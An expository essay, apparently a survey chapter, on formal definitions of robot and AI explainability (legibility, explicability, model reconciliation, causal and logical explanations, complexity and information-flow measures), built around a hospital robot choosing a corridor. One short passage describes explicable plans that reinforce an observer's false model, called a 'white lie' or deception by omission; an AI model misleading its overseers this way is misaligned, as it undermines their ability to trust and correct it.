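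The formula also puts no limit on exaggeration. It only compares the goals with each other, so a path can become more and more absurd while the true goal's probability keeps rising. Observers may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path, and call the paths under the cap a "trust region". In their experiments for *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), exaggeration inside this region made motion more legible, but exaggeration outside it made people less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

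### Explicability and its price

Legibility concerns an observer who doesn't know the goal. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, consider one who does, because she set it. They assume that people make sense of a plan by assigning each action to some task, such as "collecting" or "storing". An action that fits no task is inexplicable. The explicability of a plan, in the version they tested, is

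explicability = (number of actions the person can assign to a task) / (number of actions).

If the trip to the ward consists of eight actions and the nurse can make no sense of two of them, it scores 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues score predictability as the share of actions after which the person correctly foresees the next task. They compare it to the earlier legibility. It differs from predictability in the 2013 sense, which means that a motion is expected and is closer to explicability. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the planning approach, defines the beginning of a plan as more predictable when the observer's model contains fewer ways to finish it. At each step, the robot picks the action that leaves the fewest. Both later definitions concern foreseeing the rest of the behaviour from its beginning, and "predictability" has that meaning from here on.

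To produce explicable plans, a robot minimises

cost of the plan + *α* × distance from the plan the person expects,

where *α* sets how much her expectations count. Suppose the robot treats the wet floor as equivalent to 12 extra metres, so that the short corridor costs it 22 and the long one 16. The nurse expects the short corridor. Let the distance be 0 if the robot takes it and 1 otherwise. With *α* at 5, the long corridor wins by 21 to 22. With *α* at 10 it loses by 26 to 22, and the robot carries open cups of medicine across a wet floor because the nurse expected it to.

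The most obvious objection to explicability as a goal is that a robot can achieve it by doing its job worse, and the more mistaken the observer is, the worse the robot does. How much worse varies a great deal. In a simulated world with a rover, Zhang and colleagues' planner took at most 12 per cent more steps to get better scores. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a mock search-and-rescue task with a damaged building, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5, while the fully explicable ones averaged 16.

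People notice the difference between explicable plans and those that take the robot the least effort. Zhang and colleagues had a real robot build towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. Its least-effort plans sometimes involved more moves than seemed necessary, because they avoided the heavy blocks. Thirteen people watched videos of eight problems, each solved once with a least-effort plan and once with an explicable one, and marked the actions that made sense to them. The least-effort plans scored 0.78 for explicability and the explicable ones 0.98. Participants also rated how comprehensible each plan was overall on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages were 6.92 and 9.65. The researchers had picked problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. It is also doubtful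 that avoiding odd-looking plans was the best solution, since the robot could have explained them with a sentence about the heavy blocks.

### Explanation as a correction to the observer's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, work out what that sentence should contain. They write *M*ᴿ for the robot's model and *M*ᴴ for the human's model of the robot. The robot has a plan *π* that is the cheapest in *M*ᴿ but not in *M*ᴴ. An explanation is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ, each of which must agree with *M*ᴿ, that brings *π* closer to being the cheapest plan in the changed model, *M*′. It is complete if

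*C*(*π*, *M*′) = the lowest cost of any plan in *M*′.

The smallest such set of changes is called a minimally complete explanation. A program finds one by starting from *M*ᴴ and searching through the possible changes until the robot's plan is the best one under the changed model.

In the nurse's model, the short corridor has a penalty of 10 and the long one 16, so the robot's plan to take the long one is 6 worse than the best plan. Once she knows that the floor of the short corridor is wet, its penalty rises to 22 and the robot's plan becomes the best. This one change to her model is enough to explain the plan, provided she knows that the cups are open and how heavily the robot penalizes a wet floor. If she thinks the cups have lids, a complete explanation must also tell her that they are open. If she is also wrong about the robot's battery, the minimal explanation leaves that out.

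This closely resembles Sakai and Nagai's equation, in which an explanation removes the difference between the robot's plan and the one the user would have chosen. But because every change must agree with the robot's model, the robot can't say that a bed is blocking the short corridor when its model shows no bed there. If fresh polish makes its sensor read a dry floor as wet, the robot can still say that the floor is wet. That explanation would be false but faithful, which seems right, since the reading was why the robot turned.

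The remark that the long corridor is quieter is a harder test of the definition. Suppose the nurse wrongly believes that the robot avoids crowds. The robot's map records that the long corridor is quiet, but its route planner never uses this information. Telling her that the corridor is quiet would change her model in a way that agrees with *M*ᴿ, and could make the detour the best route in her model. The remark would then count as a minimally complete explanation, as short as the true reason.

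Chakraborti and colleagues add a further condition, monotonicity, that can exclude it. An explanation is monotonic if it remains complete whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. Once the nurse learns that the robot ignores crowds, the remark about quiet no longer accounts for the detour, but the wet floor still does. They introduced the condition for a different reason, which their own example illustrates. A robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this sees no point in the tucking. Telling her that the arm must be tucked is a minimally complete explanation. But if she then learns that the robot must also crouch, and not that tucking the arm makes it do so, the plan looks wrong again. Monotonic explanations avoid this problem but are longer.

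There can be more than one minimal explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, so the definition doesn't determine which one the robot should give.

The 2018 search-and-rescue paper tested these ideas on students. In the first study, 22 students played the robot and explained twelve plans to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve students had no limit on what they could say, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimally complete ones. Both groups were more confident that correcting the map was necessary than that it was sufficient, and many students in the group without a limit added remarks of their own.

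In the second study, 27 students played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations judged the plans correctly in the great majority of cases. So people can use such corrections, at least when only their map is wrong and they only have to judge whether a plan is the best one.

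The nurse asks a narrower question, why the robot didn't take the short corridor. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from such questions and treats each one as an extra constraint on the planning problem. Here the constraint is that the robot must use the short corridor, and the nurse can compare the resulting plan with the original. The paper allows that she and the robot may have different models, but the robot doesn't need a copy of hers to answer, because her question identifies the alternative she has in mind. The paper concedes that if they only differ in their preferences, one could count these as part of the model and go back to reconciling models.

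### A robot that fits no known model

In the earlier example, the nurse divided all her belief between the ward and the pharmacy. In practice, she might also suspect that the robot had broken down. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add this suspicion to the calculation as a special model, *M*⁰, which stands for "none of the models I had in mind". Under *M*⁰, every possible behaviour is equally likely, as if the robot moved at random. The observer gives *M*⁰ a low probability to begin with and revises it by Bayes' rule as she watches. The three measures are then proportional to the following probabilities:

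- *Explicability* is the total probability of all the models except *M*⁰, given the behaviour so far.
- *Legibility* is the total probability of those known models that are right about whatever the robot is trying to reveal, such as its goal.
- *Predictability* is the probability that the observer gives to what the robot will actually do next: *P*(rest | so far) = Σ *P*(rest | so far, *M*) × *P*(*M* | so far), added up over all the models *M*.

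The paper prints the last factor as *P*(*M*), the probability of the model before the robot moved, but the laws of probability require *P*(*M* | so far). In the corridor example, using the correct factor lowers the probability the nurse gives to the rest of the route to the ward from about 50 per cent to about 5 per cent, because it takes the robot's turn into account.

Suppose the nurse initially gives *M*⁰ a probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between the ward and the pharmacy. She thinks the robot would take the long corridor 95 per cent of the time if it were going to the pharmacy, 5 per cent if it were going to the ward, and half the time if it were moving at random. After the turn, *M*⁰ is still at 1 per cent, so explicability is 99 per cent, while legibility is 5 per cent. The turn doesn't surprise the nurse because she has a good explanation for it, but she is wrong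 to think the robot is going to the pharmacy.

If she knows the robot is going to the ward, the same turn raises *M*⁰ from 1 to about 9 per cent. Hearing about the wet floor then lowers it to about half a per cent, if she now thinks a robot bound for the ward would take the long corridor 95 per cent of the time.

In this framework, legibility can never exceed explicability, because it adds up a subset of the same probabilities. Behaviour that fits no known model therefore can't reveal the goal. Behaviour can still be explicable without being legible, as the turn towards the pharmacy shows. Predictability, however, can be high even when explicability is low. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that can't go back the way it came and has blundered into a position from which only one path remains. An observer can predict the rest of its trip without knowing what it is trying to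 do.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives the older definitions as special cases. If the observer has one known model besides *M*⁰ and judges the whole plan, the result is the earlier definition of explicability as closeness to the plan she expects. If she has several models and gives *M*⁰ no probability, the result is the 2013 definition of legibility. Giving *M*⁰ no probability also explains why legible motion needed a limit on how inefficient it could be. Suppose the robot's path is 20 metres longer than necessary for reaching the ward and 26 metres longer than necessary for reaching the pharmacy. The old formula makes the ward 95 per cent likely. But if *M*⁰ starts with a probability of 1 per cent, spread over ten possible routes, it ends up with about 98 per cent, which is surely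 closer to what a nurse would think.

The 2020 paper reports three online studies of the framework, all using maps of an office. In one, 22 people whose answers passed a check compared the same kind of detour on two maps. They found the detour more surprising on the map where the robot had passed up more routes close to the one they expected, rating it 8.2 compared with 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 (*p* = 0.04). This supports the claim that explicability depends on the alternatives as well as on the distance from the expected plan, though both the effect and the sample are small.

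In another study, 32 people saw a path that fitted two goals and 31 saw one that fitted a single goal. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second. The difference was not significant, which agrees with the theory that only the total probability of the known models matters. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The last study gives the clearest result. A robot that could have been fetching either coffee or mail moved so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail. By the older definition of legibility, this was strong evidence that it was fetching coffee, yet 27 of 30 people said it was fetching neither. When the robot took a more ordinary path to the coffee, 28 of 31 identified the goal. The researchers had told people that the robot might have other tasks, and had drawn a plant and a rubbish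 bin on the map. The study therefore shows that people will abandon their original hypotheses when someone suggests there are others, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

### Behaviour that nobody questions

On this approach, a plan that is best in the observer's model needs no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues say this on the assumption that the observer can reason as well as the planner. The students in the search-and-rescue game couldn't, and they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's plan was the best one on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a plan, and concluded that planners should take that effort into account. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a robot could simplify its model for the person, which would tell her nothing new but would make the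 plan easier to check.

Both replies assume the person wants to know whether the plan is a good one, but people also ask about behaviour they expected. If the robot takes the short corridor on a dry day and spills the medicine, an accident investigator will want to know what it was doing, even though every nurse on the ward would have predicted the route.

Explicability alone also gives the wrong result in one of the clear cases. If the silent robot whose route even its builders can't explain always happened to go the way people expect, it would get a perfect score for explicability without being explainable in any ordinary sense. But the inventors of explicability present it as a way to avoid the need for explanations, not as the capacity to give them. Model reconciliation comes much closer to defining that capacity, though only for behaviour that someone finds surprising.

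Explicable behaviour can also mislead the observer, because it need only fit something she believes, while legible and predictable behaviour must lead her to a true conclusion. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that acts out a false model of itself reinforces the mistake, and suggest that one could regard this as a white lie. In their stricter version, the robot considers only the plans that are best according to its own model and picks the one the observer most expects, so it deceives at most by omission. For the robot in the corridor, only the 16-metre route is best, so under the stricter rule it keeps the medicine off the wet floor, but the nurse is puzzled until it says something.

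### Getting hold of the observer's model

All of these definitions require knowing what an observer expects of the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the human's model, written in the same planning language as its own, which they say lets them concentrate on generating explanations. Zhang and colleagues try to learn what they need from plans whose actions people have labelled. In simulation, their estimates of explicability and predictability were generally between 50 and 150 per cent of the true value. The estimates were accurate enough to choose better plans than random selection would, but an estimate that may be off by half is a poor basis for telling a hospital how explicable its robot is.

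The Bayesian version requires less certainty about the observer, since it can spread her beliefs over several models and allow for her being a poor judge of small differences in cost. But it needs a number for every belief. If the nurse who knows the robot's destination initially gives *M*⁰ a probability of 10 per cent instead of 1, the turn into the long corridor raises it to about 53 per cent instead of 9. Whether the robot seems slightly odd or probably broken therefore depends on how much she trusted it before it moved, which can't be determined by examining the robot. Her trust will also change with experience, and after watching the robot avoid a few wet floors she may not need to ask for an explanation. The framework covers only single encounters, though Sreedharan and colleagues cite a suggestion that strange behaviour surprises people less the second time, perhaps because they have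 by then formed a new hypothesis about the robot.

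## Explanation defined in logic, causal models and information flow

Logicians define an explanation by the robot's decision rule and the facts of the case, so a computer can check one without anyone questioning a nurse. Definitions based on understanding or expectations depend instead on what the nurse is thinking, which is hard to find out.

So far the robot has ignored crowds. To show how this works, suppose it now takes the long corridor if its load can spill and the short corridor is either wet or crowded. Today the short corridor is both wet and crowded, and the cups are open.

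### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. {wet, spillable} is one, because a robot with open cups and a wet floor ahead goes the long way whether or not there is a crowd. {wet, crowded, spillable} is also sufficient, but it includes an unnecessary fact. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any fact from it would make it insufficient. The robot's decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {wet, spillable} and {crowded, spillable}. Researchers also call minimal sufficient reasons abductive explanations.

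A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change could alter the decision while everything else stays the same. One is {spillable}, since putting lids on the cups would send the robot down the short corridor. The other is {wet, crowded}, since without lids the robot would take that corridor only if it were both dry and empty. "Minimal" again means that no fact can be removed from the set, so {wet, crowded} counts even though {spillable} is smaller. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) treats abductive explanations as answers to "why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "why not?" or "how?".

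In symbols, let *v* be today's case and *κ*(*x*) the decision in any case *x*. A set *X* of features is sufficient if

for every *x* that agrees with *v* on *X*, *κ*(*x*) = *κ*(*v*),

and a set *Y* is contrastive if

for some *x* that agrees with *v* on everything outside *Y*, *κ*(*x*) ≠ *κ*(*v*).

In both cases only the minimal sets count as explanations.

Every sufficient reason shares a fact with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the contrastive facts could alter the decision even though the sufficient facts, which guarantee it, stayed the same. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the stronger result that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a fact with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. For the robot, such a set must contain "spillable" and either "wet" or "crowded", which gives the two sufficient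 reasons above. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore calculate the other kind. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often quicker than searching for the smallest sufficient reason directly.

These definitions rule out two replies that caused trouble earlier, and they do so without a test of the nurse's understanding. "A bed is blocking the short corridor" fails because it isn't one of the facts of the case. "The long corridor is quieter" fails for the original robot, whose rule didn't mention crowds, because a fact that never affects the decision can't belong to a minimal set of either kind.

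But the definitions don't determine what the robot should tell the nurse. A simple way to find a minimal sufficient reason is to start with all the facts and try to drop them one at a time. If the program tries to drop "crowded" first, it ends up with {wet, spillable}. If it tries to drop "wet" first, it ends up with {crowded, spillable}. The explanation the nurse hears could therefore depend on the order in which an engineer listed the sensors. The number of minimal sufficient reasons can also grow quickly. If a robot checked for ten hazards and took the long way whenever it found at least five, there would be 252 minimal sufficient reasons on a morning when it found all ten.

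A sufficient reason is faithful to the rule, but may not be faithful to the process that applied it. For example, the robot might check the floor first, find it wet and never look for a crowd. The set {crowded, spillable} would still be a minimal sufficient reason, although the crowd had nothing to do with today's turn.

The phrase "whatever the other facts are" also covers cases that never occur. Suppose the robot takes the long way only if its battery is above 20 per cent, and the hospital never sends it out with less. Every sufficient reason for a detour must then include the battery level, even though nurses don't need to know it.

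### Causes the explainee doesn't know about

The robot's explanation to the nurse should depend partly on what she already knows. *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, accounts for this by defining an explanation as a fact that the person does not know for certain but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event, however her other uncertainties are resolved.

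They describe the world with variables and equations. For the robot, one equation is enough:

detour = (wet or crowded) and spillable.

The equation works in only one direction. Putting lids on the cups changes the route, but pushing the robot down the short corridor doesn't put lids on the cups. Deduction can work in both directions, so someone who knows the rule and sees the detour can deduce that the cups are open, but the detour doesn't explain why they are open. Halpern and Pearl's example is a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. They argue that older definitions based on logical implication or probability don't capture this difference.

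The obvious test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. The open cups pass this test, but the wet floor fails, because the crowd would have sent the robot the long way anyway. Halpern and Pearl discuss the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match alone would have burned it down. They let the test change some other variables as well, within limits. If the second match had not fallen, the first would have made the difference, so the first is a cause. Likewise, the wet floor makes the difference if we imagine the corridor empty. All three facts about the robot therefore count as causes.

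An explanation may need more than one cause. If the forest burns only when two arsonists each drop a match, naming one of them leaves people looking for the other. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) restates Halpern's 2016 revision of the definition. The facts in the explanation must together be enough to bring about the event in every situation the person considers possible, and at least one of them must be part of a cause. The table applies this definition to the nurse, based on what she knew before the robot turned.

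| What the nurse knew | What explains the detour to her |
|---|---|
| The rule, and that the cups are open | The corridor is wet, or it is crowded |
| The rule, but nothing about the cups or the corridor | The cups are open and the corridor is wet, or the cups are open and it is crowded |
| The rule, and that the corridor is wet | The cups are open |
| All three facts, but not the rule | The rule |
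| All three facts and the rule | Nothing is left to explain |

The answers for a nurse who knows only the rule are the two minimal sufficient reasons. In this example, the logical definition describes what to tell someone who knows how the robot works but hasn't been on the ward today. Most nurses know what has happened on the ward but not how the robot works.

Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows how to treat both kinds of ignorance the same way mathematically, by adding a variable whose value is the true causal model.

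The definition still leaves a choice between "wet" and "crowded" for the nurse who knows about the cups, and it doesn't include the alternative she has in mind. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the definition to questions of the form "Why this rather than that?". This changes little when there are only two corridors. It would matter if she asked why the robot took the long way rather than waiting for the floor to dry, because the crowd and the cups might then be irrelevant.

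The definition provides no explanation for a nurse who is wrongly sure that the cups have lids, because the robot takes the short corridor in every situation she considers possible. It can fill gaps in her knowledge, but it can't correct her false beliefs. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) makes a related objection, that Halpern and Pearl don't discuss discrepancies between the explainer's beliefs and the explainee's, or whether the explainer's own beliefs are adequate. Model reconciliation was designed for errors like the nurse's.

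Halpern and Pearl say that the best test of a definition is its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples. By that standard, their definition of "explanation" does well. It doesn't define "explainable", because it applies to one event and one person at a time and doesn't require the robot to provide anything.

### Explainability as computational cost

One way to define explainability is by how much computation it takes to find explanations. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this measure in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to compare whole classes of models, such as decision trees and neural networks. They use the term "interpretability", but they measure how hard it is to explain individual decisions.

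The definition compares classes of models by how hard it is to answer a question *Q* about a model and a case. It uses complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as they get larger. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another with respect to *Q* if answering *Q* for the first belongs to a complexity class *K*₁, answering it for the second is hard for a complexity class *K*₂, and *K*₁ is strictly contained in *K*₂.

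The corridor example illustrates the questions. The first is how few facts must change to alter the decision. The answer is one, since putting lids on the cups is enough. The second is how many facts the smallest sufficient reason contains, and the answer is two. The third is whether {wet, crowded} is sufficient. It is not, because the cups might have lids. The fourth is how many of the possible cases lead to a detour if we know only that the corridor is wet, and the answer is two of the four.

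Barceló and colleagues answer these questions for three classes of model: free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that their branches may rejoin; perceptrons, which add up weighted facts and compare the total with a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons, which are a basic kind of neural network.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
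| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many cases? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial method for the problems in the other cells, and most experts believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. The comparisons rest on these unproven beliefs.

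The results mostly agree with the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models. With some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 when the question is about the smallest change. But they found that neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, but easy for perceptrons.

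The robot's rule shows why. It is a perceptron that gives one point for a wet floor, one for a crowd and two for a load that can spill, and takes the long corridor at three points or more. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a program adds facts in order of their points, highest first, until they reach the threshold by themselves. Open cups give two points, and a wet floor brings the total to three. A tree has no such ranking of facts, so a program may have to compare a great many combinations to find the smallest reason. It can still find a minimal sufficient reason quickly by dropping facts one at a time, but it can't easily tell whether another one is shorter.

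The same rule fits in a small decision tree, so whether the robot belongs to the more interpretable class can depend on how an engineer wrote the rule down. With three facts, there are only eight cases, which anyone can check by hand. The definition compares how the work grows across a class of models in the worst case, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether one particular robot is explainable.

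An explanation that a computer can find quickly may still be hard for a person to understand. A program could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for the output of a perceptron with 200 features, but that reason might contain 90 of them. Conversely, a nurse can follow a short decision tree even though finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-complete in general.

Barceló and colleagues accept most of this. They don't claim to have the right notion of interpretability, and say that most definitions relate it to people in a subjective way. They present their work as a check of whether a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom about a subjective one. They also acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of questions, and that worst cases may have little bearing on practice. Their view of neural networks does seem to hold in practice, since *Disproving XAI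 Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reported efficient methods for decision trees but continuing problems applying the formal approach to large networks.

### Explainability as always knowing why

A hospital cares less about how long a computer takes to find a reason than about whether the nurse can learn it. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, define explainability as a property of a whole system: whenever a certain effect occurs, a certain agent knows what caused it. They write this as

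□(*ψ* → ∃*X*. K*ₐ*(*X* ⇝ *ψ*)).

Here *ψ* is the effect, □ means "at every moment", and K*ₐ* means "agent *a* knows that". The formula requires that at every moment, if *ψ* holds, there is some *X* that *a* knows to be its cause. An agent knows something if it is true in every possible run that looks the same to her so far as the actual one. The cause describes which actions would have to change, at a minimum, to prevent the effect.

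The requirement varies in strength, depending on whose actions the agent must know about. The internal version requires her to know how her own actions contributed, and the external version requires her to know how everyone else's did. The full version covers all actions together.

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate this with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step until somebody bids. In a blind auction, the losing bidder sees only her own bids and the auctioneer. She knows she should have bid earlier but not how much earlier, so the auction isn't explainable to her. If everyone can see every bid, she knows exactly what she should have done, but nobody has any privacy. A third design sends all bidders a signal when the first bid arrives, without naming the bidder. This satisfies the internal version of the requirement and hides who won, provided there are at least three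 bidders, because with two the loser can work out who the winner was.

They also wrote a program that checks such requirements. It confirmed these verdicts for auctions with two to five bidders, in about ten seconds at most. It also showed that the third auction fails the external and full versions, since the loser doesn't learn enough about what the others did. Checking is therefore practical for models of up to several thousand states, but a robot's real surroundings have far more.

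In the nurse's case, the full version treats the wet floor, the crowd and the open cups as the actions of a cleaner, some visitors and a pharmacist. She sees the cups and the detour, so she can tell that the corridor is wet, crowded or both, but not which, and the cause is different in each case. If the robot then says, "The short corridor is wet," the corridor might still be crowded too. Drying the floor would have changed the route if the corridor was only wet, but not if it was also crowded. By this definition she still doesn't know the cause, even though the robot's explanation seemed perfectly good. She would know it if the robot always mentioned a crowd when there was one, and if she knew that it did. This standard is strict, but a nurse who has the floor dried and then watches the robot take the long way again might well want it.

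In another respect the definition is much too broad, because it counts the original robot, which ignored crowds and never spoke, as explainable to the nurse. She sees open cups and a detour. Only a wet floor could have caused that, so in the logic she knows the cause. The logic assumes that an agent knows every possible run of the system, remembers everything it has observed and draws every conclusion that follows. The real nurse asked her question because she didn't know the robot's rule.

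This makes the definition fail on one of the clear cases. Suppose a neural network chooses the route and its builders can't explain its choices, but the nurse can observe everything that goes into it. If the network isn't random, only one run fits what she sees, so she counts as knowing the cause of the route even though nobody in the hospital could state it. An engineer could partly fix this by adding runs in which the robot follows other rules, so that she no longer knows which rule it uses, but the definition would still assume that she reasons perfectly.

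Finkbeiner and colleagues anticipate this objection and say they are describing explainability only in an information-theoretic sense. They regard getting from such a system to one that explains itself to people as an interdisciplinary problem outside their paper's scope, and they point to user studies on which explanations people prefer and how to display them. This division of labour is reasonable if the requirement is treated as necessary rather than sufficient. If even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the cause from what the nurse sees, a better screen won't help unless it gives her more information.

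In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) say that no definition of explainability is universally correct, because so much depends on the context and the agents. They see this as an argument for their approach, since engineers can write different requirements in the same language and check them all with the same method. In one example, an applicant chooses a job to apply for, and a recruiter has a preferred job and gender in mind. In the explainable version, the applicant sees the recruiter's preferences after the decision, so she knows what would have got her the offer. In the unexplainable version, she knows only that something should have been different. A company that rejects women and lets them find out would be explainable by the definition used here, which seems correct, even though the company would be treating them unfairly.

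### How simple a faithful explanation can be

These definitions all allow an explanation of a single event. Other researchers require an explanation to reproduce what a system does, and prove that it can't always be simple. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* used in place of the system's function *f*. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. If *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, *g* and *f* must give different answers for at least one input.

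The proof is short. If *g* agreed with *f* everywhere, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is a contradiction.

How much this matters depends on where the errors fall. A nurse might sum up the new rule as "it takes the long corridor whenever its load can spill". That is right in seven of the eight possible cases. The exception is a robot with open cups and a dry, empty corridor ahead, which might be what happens on most mornings. Rao accordingly distinguishes the worst error from the average error over the cases that actually arise. (The rule itself is too small for the theorem to apply, since the constant would swamp it.)

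Rao's theorem also doesn't show that any particular neural network lacks a simple and exact explanation. A network with a million parameters might compute the three-fact rule, in which case its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny and one sentence describes it exactly. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so an engineer can't use the theorem to identify such networks.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the system's performance and the difficulty of its task. They prove that four things can't all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Their inequality is

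E[−log *Q*(*Y* | *X*)] + E[*ℓ* + 2 log(*ℓ* + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y* | *X*)] + *c*.

E is the average over the inputs *X* and correct outputs *Y* that the environment supplies. *Q*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability the system gives to the correct output, so the first term is small when the system performs well. *ℓ* is the length of the explanation in code. *C*(*Y* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output, and *c* is a constant. If the correct outputs are complex and the system is good at producing them, the explanation has to be long.

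The inequality rules nothing out for the robot in the corridor. The robot outputs either "short" or "long", and a tiny program can print either word, so the right-hand side is never large. The inequality can rule out more for a system that writes essays or draws pictures, but Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can calculate the complexity in practice, even for those tasks. They hypothesize that such tasks are complex, on the grounds that no program wrote good text before large language models.

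"Completely faithful" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that a fixed program can recover the system's output probabilities from the explanation. For a robot that always turns the same way in the same circumstances, the word "long" meets this condition for today's trip, although it tells the nurse only what she has already seen. The proof still holds, because requiring more of an explanation would only make it longer, but the theorem is about describing behaviour rather than giving reasons for it.

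Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incompletely faithful. The advice is sensible, but it makes explanations sound less trustworthy than they need to be. An explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful in the ordinary sense. The explanation {wet, spillable}, for example, leaves out most of what the robot might do, but everything it implies about the robot's rule is true.

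They also answer the complaint that nobody can define interpretability. To prove that an interpretable explanation is impossible, they need only one condition that every such explanation must meet, and they choose shortness, because people can read and remember only so much. A long text can be easy to follow if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, but they reply that a short program could produce the same text, so a short explanation would still exist. The argument works for proving impossibility, but shortness doesn't show that an explanation is good enough for the nurse, since "traversal cost exceeded on edge 4" is only six words long.

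## The argument that the word has too many meanings

The robot in the corridor is explainable by some definitions and not by others, and the definitions don't even agree on what sort of thing explainability is. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat it as an ability of the user, Finkbeiner and colleagues as a property of a whole system, and Barceló and colleagues measure the related notion of interpretability as a computational cost. Some researchers conclude that nobody should try to define the word. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, reports that they consider such attempts futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary. One argument for this view has three premises:

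1. People use "explainability" in many senses.
2. These senses share no core that is precise enough to serve as a definition.
3. Fixing one sense would exclude legitimate uses of the word or mislead readers.

Therefore, nobody should give a general definition.

### Many words and many senses

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on embodied agents, meaning robots and virtual characters that can interact with people face to face. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, found 263 papers from 2009 to 2019. The two main authors rated each paper separately, discussed their disagreements and kept 32. They then sorted the papers by the terms in their titles, reducing each word to its root, so that "expressive" counted as expressivity.

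| Term in the title | Papers | What one of these papers is about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 12 | A learning robot shows its teacher what it knows and what is unclear to it |
| Explainability | 9 | A robot tries to bring a person's model of it into line with its own |
| Expressivity | 3 | A robot shows what it is trying to do and why it can't |
| Understandability | 2 | A robot conveys how heavy an object is by the way it lifts it |
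| Predictability | 2 | Predicting how people will reach for things |
| Communicability | 2 | A robot helps people anticipate what it will do in new situations |
| None of these | 5 | A robot adapts its movements to what a person intends |

(Two papers appear under both transparency and explainability, and the review's table lists 33 papers instead of 32.)

This is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. It shows that researchers use many words, but those words could all mean the same thing. Wallkötter and colleagues consider the definitions given under the other terms consistent with those given for explainability. Sorting papers by word root also groups unrelated ones together. Both papers under "predictability" seem, from their titles, to be about predicting what people will do or want, not about whether people can predict the robot.

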